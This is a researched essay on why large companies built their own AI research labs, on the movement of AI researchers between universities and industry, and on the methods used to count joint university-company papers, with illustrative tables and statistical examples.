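Complementary assets and access to private data raise the value of in-house research, V_in. The value of outside research, V_out, falls when research leaks to rivals, when know-how leaves with a student, or when a university cannot carry out the project. This last problem has a precedent. According to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, American companies built their first big research labs when the country's universities were behind the world's best.

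The numbers in this example are invented. A successful project raises the company's revenue by 0.1%. A project in the company's own lab succeeds one time in ten. A university project succeeds one time in twenty because the researchers know less about the product, and the company keeps only half the gain because competitors read the same paper. Each project costs the company the same either way, so cost doesn't affect the comparison.

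| | Platform company | Mid-sized company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| Gain from one success | $50 million | $2 million |
| Average value inside (V_in) | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Average value outside (V_out) | $1.25 million | $50,000 |
| Extra value per project | $3.75 million | $150,000 |
| Projects a year (N) | 40 | 10 |
| Total extra value | $150 million | $1.5 million |
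| Fixed cost of a lab (F) | $50 million | $10 million |

The platform company gets back three times the cost of its lab, while the mid-sized company gets back only 15%, even though its lab costs a fifth as much. Both have the same skill and luck, but an improvement applies to 25 times as much revenue at the platform company, which also has more products to improve.

If each project cost $500,000, the mid-sized company would lose money on university projects as well. It would do best to wait for published results or buy a finished service from a larger company. The value of a success also depends on what a company sells. A $2 billion company that sells speech recognition might gain 5% in revenue from a success instead of 0.1%. Its extra value would then be $75 million a year, which would easily justify a $10 million lab.

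The inequality gives no reason to avoid working with universities once a company has a lab. Some projects, such as theory or tests on public data, gain little from being done in-house, and for these a university partner costs less and brings ideas the company lacks. The lab's staff also know which professors are worth approaching. A company could therefore do far more of its own research and also write more joint papers.

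### How the labs began

Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, began in 2011 as a part-time project. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor working at Google, told the engineer Jeff Dean about an internal experiment with neural networks when they met in an office kitchen. Dean joined, using the one day a week that Google let engineers spend on their own ideas. He brought in the researcher Greg Corrado, and Ng brought in his graduate student Quoc Le.

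The group's best-known early experiment used Google's machines and data. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) described a network with more than a billion connections, spread over 16,000 processor cores in the company's data centres. Most networks at the time had ten million connections at most. They trained it on unlabelled still images from YouTube, which Google owns, and one of its units learned to respond to cats. They also reported a 70% relative improvement on a standard image test with some 20,000 categories, though the network was still right only about 16% of the time.

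Google's experiment fits the inequality well. The company already had the data centres, videos and engineers, so the fixed cost of starting was small. But the advantage of having more hardware was limited. A few months after Dean and Ng published their account in June 2012, three researchers in Toronto changed the field using two graphics cards.

Google hired Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever by buying their company, DNNresearch, which had no products or services. They had incorporated it in 2012, and the purchase became public in March 2013, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Levine's *Google Buys Neural Net Startup, Boosting Its Speech Recognition, Computer Vision Chops* reported that Google had recently given Hinton's research group a $600,000 grant. Google had therefore tried paying the university first, though the university's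 student newspaper described the money as an investment in the start-up. Neither side released the price, but the journalist Cade Metz later put it at $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind also bid.

Know-how is the most likely explanation for that price, since anyone could read the AlexNet paper and four companies still competed to employ its authors. Ahmed and Wahed describe a pattern of large technology companies buying dozens of start-ups mainly for their AI staff.

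Facebook announced its lab, Facebook AI Research, in December 2013. Its director, Yann LeCun, kept his professorship at New York University. Facebook had enormous numbers of photographs to sort and posts to rank, which fits the data explanation. The financial case is weaker, because with Facebook's 2013 revenue of about $7.9 billion and the table's other figures for the platform company, a lab would have returned about $24 million a year on a cost of $50 million.

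Baidu, the Chinese search company, would have fallen further short of the threshold, with revenue of about $5.3 billion. It opened a deep learning institute in Beijing in early 2013, and in May 2014 it hired Ng as chief scientist and opened a lab in California. Invented numbers are not proof that either company made a mistake, but they suggest that both were paying for future business. Facebook's revenue passed $17 billion in 2015, which would have been enough. Baidu's users were nearly all in China, yet it put its new lab a few miles from Stanford, which supports the argument about know-how.

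Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, fits the pattern least well. DeepMind had no product, and its best-known work was a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, which needed no user data. Some of the value came later from Google's size. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, a saving that would be worth little to a company with few servers. Rivalry probably counted too, since Facebook had reportedly also tried to buy DeepMind, and a simple comparison of V_in and V_out leaves out the harm to Google if a competitor got the team.

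DeepMind also shows how large F can become. Eastwood reports that Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities for AI research in 2021. That probably overstates one year's running costs, because it matches a £1.1 billion loan that Google's parent company wrote off in DeepMind's 2019 accounts, but a university department could not afford even half that sum.

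OpenAI faced the same problem, but it had no search engine or social network to make its results valuable. Its founders, who included Sutskever, set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In March 2019 its leaders created a company that could take investors' money, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment. They wrote that they wanted to "rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent", the two things that had become most expensive. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

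OpenAI had a large fixed cost and no existing business to pay for it, so it partnered with a company that owned complementary assets and also began building a business of its own. Microsoft provided computing power and customers, and in 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3. OpenAI was selling the model itself, whereas research at Google and Facebook had mostly served to improve other products.

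### Why the labs published

Companies let researchers publish partly as a condition of employment. *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013), in the student newspaper The Varsity, quotes Hinton as saying that the deal let him and his students "publish whenever and whatever we like". *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) reviews research finding that scientists in many fields accept lower salaries for the right to publish. Economists have usually treated a company's publishing policy as a bargain between scientists who want recognition and managers who worry about imitation. Publishing also makes good scientists more visible to other employers, which is another disadvantage for the company.

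Reputation helped managers as well as scientists. Few executives can tell whether basic research is good, but they can see whether outsiders cite it and build on it. Shvadron cites a former member of Google Brain who wrote that Google for some time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work.

Shvadron argues that companies benefit from research that outsiders do for free. In 1986, for example, two IBM researchers discovered a new kind of superconductor, and scientists elsewhere wrote 6,166 papers that cited theirs. Shvadron values the 16 IBM patents that cited the original paper at $146 million, and another 563 that cited the outsiders' later papers at $1.9 billion. In the study's data, only 7% of company papers were cited directly by one of the company's own patents, but a further 33% were cited indirectly, through outsiders' research.

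A promising discovery attracts both outside research and company money, so Shvadron needed a way to tell whether the outside research itself affected what companies did. Journals group papers into issues more or less at random, and a famous scientist's paper draws more readers to the other papers in its issue. Company papers in these issues led to more outside research. The companies then published and patented more, collaborated more with academics and kept more of their scientists, which is the reverse of what a manager worried about poaching would expect.

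Shvadron's data covers American listed companies from 1990 to 2012, so it ends as deep learning begins. But Shvadron finds the largest benefits in new fields and at companies with complementary assets, conditions that fit Google and Facebook in 2013 quite well.

Companies also benefited from sharing software. Google released its deep learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017. Both companies kept their data and the services that these tools improved. The earlier tools Theano and Caffe had come from universities. A company whose software becomes the standard can hire students who already know it and use improvements that outsiders contribute. It can also run a new method from a university paper with little rewriting.

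### When the model is the product

Publishing research openly made sense when companies sold something other than the research. Once a company charges for access to a model, a detailed paper on how to train it helps competitors build the same product. The company's data and computing power also protect it less, because competitors can collect most of the text that language models learn from and can rent chips if they have enough money. Rivals therefore gain more from each disclosure, and the company loses more profit when they do.

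Google's transformer is the clearest example of a company's published research helping a competitor. Google researchers published this network design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, including the one behind ChatGPT, which came to compete with Google's search engine. Google also used the transformer throughout its own products, so publishing it was not obviously a bad decision at the time. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer describe a similar case at Xerox, whose research centre in Palo Alto produced ideas that helped Apple and Microsoft more than Xerox, although Xerox's laser printers paid for much of the research.

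Recruiting remains a reason to publish, but a weaker one. Researchers who want to work on the largest models have few employers to choose from, and high pay and company shares can make up for publishing less. A lab's reputation depends less on papers when customers can try the model. Companies still benefit from outside research, but few university groups can afford to repeat or extend the largest experiments, so companies gain less by explaining them.

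Companies have kept sharing tools more than their other work, because a company that sells models gains as much as anyone from well-tested software and from graduates who know how to use it. Companies that earn their money elsewhere can also still afford to give models away. When Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 why Meta, Facebook's parent company, released its Llama models for anyone to download, he said that selling access to models was not its business.

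## Internships, dual appointments and hiring between universities and companies

Even a company that lets its researchers publish freely produces joint papers only when someone connects it to a university. Most of these connections depend on one person and end when that person graduates, changes jobs or no longer has shared work to do.

### How a joint paper comes about

The 2017 transformer paper counts as a joint university-company paper because it lists the University of Toronto as the affiliation of Aidan Gomez, who was a student intern at Google Brain. The other seven authors did the work as Google employees.

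A research internship usually lasts three or four months. The student works on a problem that a company researcher suggested, uses the company's machines and data, and writes up the result with that researcher and sometimes with the university adviser. Students normally lose access to the company's code and data on their last day, so the collaboration rarely continues after the paper unless the company invites them back, keeps them on part-time during term or offers them a job.

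Some doctoral students work at a company throughout their degree. Meta sometimes lets students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv join its research lab FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research) while they take a doctorate at a local university, according to a press report that Parekh quotes in *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*. Hugo Touvron and Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote Meta's first Llama paper, studied this way. France has a standard three-year contract for such arrangements, and the state pays the company part of the cost. The student may have written several joint papers by the time the degree and the formal link end.

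Sponsored projects produce fewer joint papers than one would expect from their budgets. A company can sign a contract for specific work, typically for one to three years, or give a professor's group money with no conditions. Google's Faculty Research Awards, for example, were one-year gifts. Either kind of funding leads to a joint paper only if a company researcher joins the work, and a gift often results only in an acknowledgment in the group's paper. The relationship tends to end when the funding runs out or when the employee who arranged it changes jobs.

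Hiring graduates also leads to joint papers. Graduates who take company jobs usually have unfinished research, which they complete with their former advisers over the following year or two. They often list both the university where they did the research and the company that now employs them. These papers stop once the old work is finished and the new job takes up the researcher's time.

Professors who also work at a company can link it to their university for a decade or more, because they take on new students every year and can involve each of them in the company's work.

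### How many graduates and professors move

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to the MIT study that Eastwood describes. It has probably changed little since. According to Stanford's annual AI Index, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to universities in 2022, compared with 40.9% and 41.6% in 2011. The AI Index figures are reported in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

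If the number of AI doctorates doubled between 2011 and 2022, universities would have hired about as many new graduates in 2022 as in 2011, despite their falling share. Companies would have hired more than three times as many as they did in 2011.

Companies have also hired established professors. The study that Eastwood describes found that this hiring had risen eightfold since 2006, but from a small base. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted one AI professor leaving a North American university for industry in 2004 and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. In an updated version of their data in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), departures fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019.

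Moves from universities to AI companies seem to have picked up again in 2026. 爱范儿 cites a rough count by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 张 writes that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta.

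The hiring has also spread beyond computer science. Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia between May and July, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said in September that she worried about losing faculty to AI companies (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

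The best evidence on how likely an ordinary academic is to leave for industry comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a 2026 University of Chicago working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues. They matched people who had published AI papers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

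The exit rate rose by about half, far less than the eightfold rise in hiring. The two figures are compatible because the number of departures also grows as the field does. They also cover different people, since the Census records include doctoral students and other staff as well as professors. A student who worked as a paid teaching assistant and then took a company job counts as leaving academia. "Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, which were a common destination for leavers over 45.

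About 70% of researchers who left academia for industry were still in industry up to five years later. By 2019 industry employed 68% of AI researchers, up from 48% in 2001, though its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

### Who leaves, and for what

Young, highly cited researchers are the most likely to move from academia to industry. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and used the listed affiliations to reconstruct researchers' careers. Of the roughly 60,700 researchers they could follow for at least five years, 8% had made this move.

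They then estimated what made a move more likely, using a standard model in which the chance that an academic leaves in year t, having stayed until then, is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate, each x is a characteristic of the researcher, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic matters. With seniority, gender, field and year held constant, β was 0.568 for having published a deep learning paper that year. Since exp(0.568) is about 1.76, those researchers were 76% more likely to leave. When the model also included citations, number of papers and co-authors, the figure fell to 19%. Much of the deep learning effect therefore arose because companies wanted highly cited people, many of whom worked on deep learning. Among researchers with the same number of citations, those who wrote fewer papers were more likely to move.

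The paper gives no clear answer on whether writing papers with company researchers leads to a company job. Academics with more company co-authors were more likely to leave academia in a simple version of the model but less likely in the full one. The measures of company co-authors and of all co-authors are closely correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also paired each leaver with a similar academic who stayed and compared their citation rankings. Leavers gained about eight percentile points when they moved but then lost 0.7 points a year, so the advantage disappeared after roughly ten years.

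A follow-up using a different database, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), again found that young, highly cited scholars from leading universities were the most likely to leave, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports the study's estimate that researchers about five years into their careers, with work among the most cited, were 100 times as likely to move the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The estimate compares two extremes, so it is a poor guide to how likely a typical researcher is to move.

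These studies use the affiliations on papers to identify where people work, so they miss many of the people who stop publishing after moving to companies. Akcigit and colleagues used employment records instead. They found that three years after moving, academics who went to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved to another university. The patents of those who went to industry rose more than sixfold, though from a low base.

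Pay is an obvious reason for academics to move to companies. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. These figures exclude unexercised stock options, so the real gap was probably wider, and they end before ChatGPT set off a new round of bidding for researchers. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, put the average American computer science professor's pay at $113,000 a year and total pay for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000. Moving to a company raised AI researchers' earnings by 63% relative to academics who changed universities, compared with 23% for scientists in general.

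Professors who leave often mention resources before money. Anca Dragan of Berkeley said she needed the data, computing power and budget at Google DeepMind for research on the safety of advanced AI, according to 爱范儿. The Census data offer some support, as the share of young academics moving each year to firms with over 1,000 employees and more than 20 years in business rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while moves to other firms did not increase. The large, older firms had the most computing power, but they also paid well, so these data cannot separate the two motives. The timing fits the arrival of the transformer, though other things also changed around then.

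### What happens to the students left behind

Universities also lose teaching when professors leave for companies. To measure the effect on students, Gofman and Jin compared universities that lost many AI professors with universities that lost few. They searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors in North America who moved to a company, or added a company role to their university post, between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. A check at four universities suggested that the search caught about 71% of AI professors, so the true number of departures was probably higher.

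The AI professors who left were unusually influential. At the universities they left, they had about 5% of their AI colleagues' combined citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018.

Their outcome was the number of students who later founded AI start-ups. The sample was 504 founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. In simplified form, their main equation was

ln(1 + founders) = university effect + year effect + β × departure rate + φ × department rank

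where the departure rate is the share of a university's AI professors who left each year, averaged over a period before the students graduated. The university effect removes lasting differences, such as Stanford's location, and the year effect removes trends common to all universities. A negative β means that universities produced fewer founders than expected after losing professors.

A one-standard-deviation increase in tenured professors' departures four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders among those students. Their start-ups raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors, some of whom may have left because they did not get tenure.

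The timing supports the idea that students lost the professors' teaching. Most students who graduated four to six years after a departure had never met the professor, whereas those who overlapped could still learn something. The effect was strongest for master's and doctoral students, for deep learning professors and for the highest-ranked computer science departments. It did not extend to other kinds of information technology start-up, so a general decline at the affected universities is unlikely. Gofman and Jin also used prestigious fellowships as a sign of quality and found no evidence that the best doctoral applicants had gone elsewhere.

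The effect on start-up numbers is small in absolute terms. An average university in the sample produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall means one fewer founder every 30 years. Start-up numbers are also an indirect measure of teaching, since most graduates never found a company. A professor's departure could affect the training of ordinary researchers more or less than it affects the number of founders. Ahmed of MIT told Eastwood that departures leave fewer academics to train the next generation.

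### Professors with two employers

Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's count, 70 kept a university post. Many American universities let full-time professors spend about one day a week on outside work, which is enough for consulting but not for running a lab. A professor who wants to do more can take unpaid leave, often for up to two years, or go part-time at the university and hold a second job at the company.

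When Yann LeCun took charge of Facebook's lab in 2013, he said he would continue teaching and doing research part-time at New York University. Facebook placed one of the lab's offices a block from the university's main campus and agreed to do research with the university's Center for Data Science. LeCun directed the lab until 2018, then became Facebook's chief AI scientist. He left at the end of 2025 to start his own company and kept his professorship.

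The case for dual affiliation is that universities cannot match company pay, so they are better off sharing a researcher than losing one. When LeCun stayed at New York University part-time, students could still work with him. They could also meet company researchers and work on problems that needed more computing power than the university had. The company got early contact with good students. LeCun argued in 2018 that new concepts and theory do well in universities, while large engineering projects do well in companies. Someone who works at both can put a project where it fits best.

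Benjamin Recht and Alexei Efros of Berkeley and David Forsyth of Illinois replied the same year with a blog post called *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. Facebook had just opened labs in Seattle and Pittsburgh with professors from nearby universities. The three argued that such professors would put the company first, and that their students and universities would suffer.

The conflicts of interest are easiest to see in student supervision. A professor who is also a company manager may steer a thesis towards the company's problems, perhaps unintentionally. If the student then interns in the professor's company lab, one person controls both the degree and the pay. Disputes can also arise over who owns an invention, and over whether a thesis can include a result before the company has approved it. Universities usually handle these problems by requiring professors to declare outside work, by appointing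 a second supervisor and by agreeing ownership in advance. These steps help with specific disputes but do less about the choice of research topics, which is hard for an outsider to question. A related conflict arises when a professor comments publicly on the regulation of an industry that employs them.

How a dual appointment affects teaching depends on how the professor divides their time. LeCun kept teaching a graduate course on deep learning, and New York University's recordings of the 2020 and 2021 versions are free online, so he could reach far more people than in a lecture hall. But a part-time professor usually teaches fewer courses and supervises fewer students. The university can use the saved salary to hire someone else, who may be less expert. Gofman and Jin combined full and partial departures in their main measures, so their results do not show whether keeping a university post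 protects students.

Academic AI researchers have become somewhat more likely to hold more than one job. Akcigit and colleagues found that, on average, 9.9% did so between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5% between 2017 and 2021. Income from second jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6% of their earnings, while for scientists in general it stayed at about 5%. The records leave out most consulting fees. They also classify people by their best-paid job, so a professor who earns more from a company than from a university counts as an industry researcher. The 11.5% therefore probably excludes arrangements like LeCun's.

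Some of the professors whom Fortune (2025) interviewed had seen no change in how often companies and universities agree on dual appointments. But Anasse Bari of New York University thought that these appointments had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

Leave is a weaker link than a dual post because the professor has to decide to come back. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on leave in March 2026, according to 张. In Gonzalez's ideal cycle, professors go to companies, learn something and bring it back to their students. But he expected most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, since it is hard to return to a university where graduate students have very little equipment.

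### Whether hiring raises or lowers the number of joint papers

A professor's move to a company can raise the number of joint papers at first and lower it later. The professor's unfinished papers with university colleagues and students now have a company author. As this work runs out, the professor publishes less and has fewer university contacts. The university has also lost someone who might have worked with companies.

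Suppose a professor writes four papers a year, of which an average of 0.5 are joint papers with a company. By the third year after a move, total output falls to 1.4 papers a year, in line with the 65% drop that Akcigit and colleagues measured. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Year after the move | Papers written | Joint papers | Joint papers if the professor had stayed | Difference |
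|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 and later | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

If ten such professors leave every year, there are 22 more joint papers in the first year than if everyone had stayed, and 27 more in the second. The gain then shrinks, and by the tenth year it has become a small loss. If hiring speeds up, the decline comes later, because recent leavers, who are still finishing work with their old colleagues, outnumber earlier ones.

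Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. Some professors who leave for companies build strong partnerships from there by taking on interns from their old departments or funding former colleagues. A university that replaces a departing professor with someone equally well connected also loses little. If professors who left kept writing 0.5 joint papers a year with university colleagues, the later loss would disappear.

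Hiring can quickly strain a partnership between a company and a university. In February 2015, Uber and Carnegie Mellon University announced that they would work together on self-driving cars. By that spring, Uber had hired about 40 researchers and engineers from the university's robotics centre, who would otherwise have been natural partners for the joint work.

No study described here tests the whole pattern. The fall in publishing that Akcigit and colleagues found makes the later decline plausible, but they did not separate joint papers from others. Jurowetzki and colleagues filtered out internships and short double affiliations, which produce many joint papers, and left changes in co-authorship to future research. The Census data would allow a direct test because they link each researcher's papers to a dated employment record. Someone could count the papers that researchers who moved to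 companies wrote with university colleagues in each year before and after the move, and compare those counts with the same counts for academics who changed universities.

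## How joint papers are counted

Anyone counting joint papers across a whole field must decide what to compare the total with, how to credit an author with two employers, and what to do when the record doesn't show where an author worked. Depending on these choices, the same papers can show collaboration growing, shrinking or staying level.

### Number, joint share and partner rate

Suppose a set of papers contains J joint papers, C company-only papers and A academic-only papers. Then:

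- number of joint papers = J
- joint share = J ÷ (A + C + J)
- partner rate = J ÷ (C + J)

In a growing field, the number of joint papers can rise while the joint share falls. The partner rate excludes academic-only papers, so it comes closest to showing whether companies that publish still do so with universities. The rate falls when companies publish more on their own.

The joint share and the partner rate can differ widely. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of these, 16,226 had a company author, and 1,574 of those had only company authors. That gives a joint share of 25% and a partner rate of 90%. A high partner rate doesn't mean that companies often work with universities, because a company that publishes one paper a year,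 written with a professor, has a partner rate of 100%.

Some studies can't separate joint papers from company-only ones. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to sort 56,800 conference papers into those with a company author and those without. They didn't try to identify company-only papers because the 400 hand-labelled papers they used to develop the method included just 11, too few to test whether the model could identify them. A fall in a measure like theirs could mean that companies are working less with universities, publishing less on their own, or both.

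### Full and fractional counting

These measures sort whole papers into groups. Studies that rank institutions or compare sectors also have to divide the credit for each paper. Ahmed and Wahed illustrate this with LeCun's posts at New York University and Facebook. Suppose he writes a paper with one co-author who works only for Google.

Under full counting, New York University, Facebook and Google each get one credit, so a single paper produces three. Under fractional counting, the paper produces one credit in total, and each affiliation receives

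(1 ÷ number of authors) × (1 ÷ number of that author's affiliations)

Each author therefore has half a credit. LeCun's half is split equally between New York University and Facebook, a quarter each. The other author's half goes to Google. In total, the companies receive three quarters of the credit and the university receives one quarter.

*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, a 2025 paper on machine-learning conferences, instead divides credit equally among a paper's distinct affiliations, so three institutions would each get 1/3. The *Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), a comparison of universities, divides credit by the addresses printed on a paper, so a university with two of five addresses gets 0.4.

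Full counting gives every institution on a paper full credit, while fractional counting divides the credit among them. Full counting therefore favors institutions that appear on papers with many partners. Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many more papers companies and universities published at AI conferences after 2012 than they would have without the rise of deep learning. With full counting, companies gained about 47 papers per conference per year and the world's top 50 universities gained 40. With fractional counting, the gains were 26 and 18. For universities ranked 51 to 100, the estimate changed from a gain of 4, too small to distinguish from zero, to a loss of 6. These universities appeared on about as many papers as expected, but had a smaller share of each.

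According to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), most studies of publication records use full counting. One common argument for it is that fractional counting discourages collaboration. The paper offers the opposite view, that fractional counting is neutral and full counting gives collaboration an unfair advantage. Both rules are valid for a study of partnership. Full counting shows how often an institution takes part, while fractional counting gives a rough idea of how much of the work it does.

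A paper counts as joint if it has at least one author from a company and one from a university. As in full counting, each side's share of the authors doesn't matter, so a paper by nine Google employees and a university intern counts the same as one by five company researchers and five academics. Epoch AI classifies models by a stricter rule that requires each side to supply at least 30% of the authors.

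LeCun's paper with the Google researcher also counts as joint, although both authors work mainly for companies. A database that kept only one affiliation per person could record a paper LeCun wrote alone as company-only or academic-only instead of joint. Ahmed and Wahed used Scopus, a commercial database, partly because it keeps all of an author's affiliations, unlike Microsoft Academic Graph, a free alternative at the time.

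An institution can also gain papers without anyone doing more research. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, imagine a research institute with two researchers and a college with three, each of whom publishes one article. If two people from a nearby university add the institute as a second affiliation, its full count rises from two to four, passing the college's three. A company that gives professors part-time posts gains papers in the same way, and the professors might have written some of them anyway.

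Authors with both university and company posts probably have little effect on the count of joint papers across science as a whole. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million articles which found that, in every discipline, under 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company. AI likely has more such authors, because many of its professors took company posts and kept their university ones. A rise in joint papers can therefore reflect more dual appointments as well as more teams working together.

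### Preprints from 2021 to 2025

A study of preprints shows how much the measures can differ. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review, and most AI researchers post theirs on the site arXiv. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected every paper they could find in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, from January 2021 to December 2025. There were 12,520 in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025. Authors choose their papers' categories, and many of these papers are mainly about machine learning, computer vision or language.

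Each author's institution came from the OpenAlex catalogue, or from the web version of the paper if OpenAlex didn't have it. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown. If the model could not identify any institution, it ran again using the authors' email addresses, where an ending such as bu.edu indicates Boston University. On 100 papers checked by hand, this second step raised the labels' accuracy from 87% to 93%.

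About a third of the papers still had unknown affiliations. Maganur and Kejriwal read a random sample of 50 of them from each year, then reassigned the rest of that year's unknown papers in the proportions they found in the sample. The percentages in this table come from their yearly counts.

| Year | Joint papers | Joint share of classified papers | Partner rate | Papers of unknown affiliation | Joint share after reassignment |
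|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,528 | 29.7% | 77.6% | 32.1% | 26.6% |
| 2022 | 3,186 | 30.7% | 79.5% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| 2023 | 4,623 | 29.6% | 79.1% | 28.5% | 24.6% |
| 2024 | 6,412 | 27.5% | 77.1% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 7,441 | 26.2% | 74.2% | 36.7% | 27.6% |

The number of joint papers nearly tripled, but their share of classified papers fell by 3.5 percentage points because academic-only and company-only papers each grew about 3.5-fold. The partner rate also fell, from about 78% to 74%, so companies were publishing alone slightly more often. After reassignment, however, the joint share was about 27% in 2021 and 28% in 2025, and the partner rate rose from 75% to 76%.

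The apparent decline disappears because joint papers made up more of the sample of unknown papers in 2025 (15 of 50) than in 2021 (10 of 50). Each paper that Maganur and Kejriwal read from 2025 represents about 330 of that year's 16,462 unknown papers. If they had happened to draw 10 joint papers in 2025 instead of 15, the joint share after reassignment would have been 23.9%, and the decline would have remained.

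If a proportion p of a random sample of n papers is joint, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true proportion will usually lie within about two standard errors of p. For the 2025 sample, p is 0.3 and n is 50, so the standard error is 0.065 and the margin is about 13 percentage points either way. Unknown papers were 36.7% of the total, so the margin on the joint share of all papers is 0.367 × 13, or roughly 5 points. The same calculation for 2021 gives a margin of about 3.6 points. The estimated change in the joint share between 2021 and 2025 is a rise of 1 point, with a combined margin of about 6 points either way.

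That range includes the full 3.5-point fall among the classified papers, no change, and a modest rise. It does not account for any mistakes by the language model. If the model was wrong about 7% of the time every year, its errors would affect the level of the joint share more than the trend, but nobody checked its accuracy year by year.

The number of joint preprints certainly grew from 2021 to 2025, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the samples. Even if every unknown paper in 2021 had been joint, there would have been 6,549 joint papers that year, fewer than the 7,441 that the model identified in 2025. The share of preprints that were joint probably changed by no more than a few points, and the data can't settle whether it rose or fell. The data also begin in 2021, when the share of joint papers at major conferences had already stopped rising, so they don't cover the earlier period of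 growth.

Checking 500 papers by hand from each year instead of 50 would take little extra work and would shrink the margin of error on the change from about 6 points to less than 2.

### Comparing joint papers with random mixing

Larger teams are more likely to include both a company researcher and an academic, simply because they have more people. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, the average preprint had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. They therefore compared the joint share with the share they would expect if authors were put together at random:

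index = observed joint share ÷ expected joint share

Let p be the proportion of all authors who are academics, with everyone else working for companies. A paper with k authors is academic-only with probability pᵏ and company-only with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that it is joint is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

The expected joint share is the average, over all the papers in a month, of the probability that a paper would have both academic and corporate authors if its authors were drawn at random. For example, if 80% of authors are academics and the rest work at companies, the probability for a paper with five authors is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 1 − 0.328 − 0.0003, or about 67%. If 20% of such papers were joint, the index, which is the actual share divided by the expected share, would be 0.20 ÷ 0.67, or 0.30.

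From January 2021 to November 2025, the monthly index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37. Counting every paper of unknown affiliation as not joint lowers these values. After those papers were reassigned, the values were mostly between 0.33 and 0.47. The December 2025 value was 0.006 because only 12 of more than 3,000 papers were labelled joint. Maganur and Kejriwal attributed this to incomplete data and disregarded that month.

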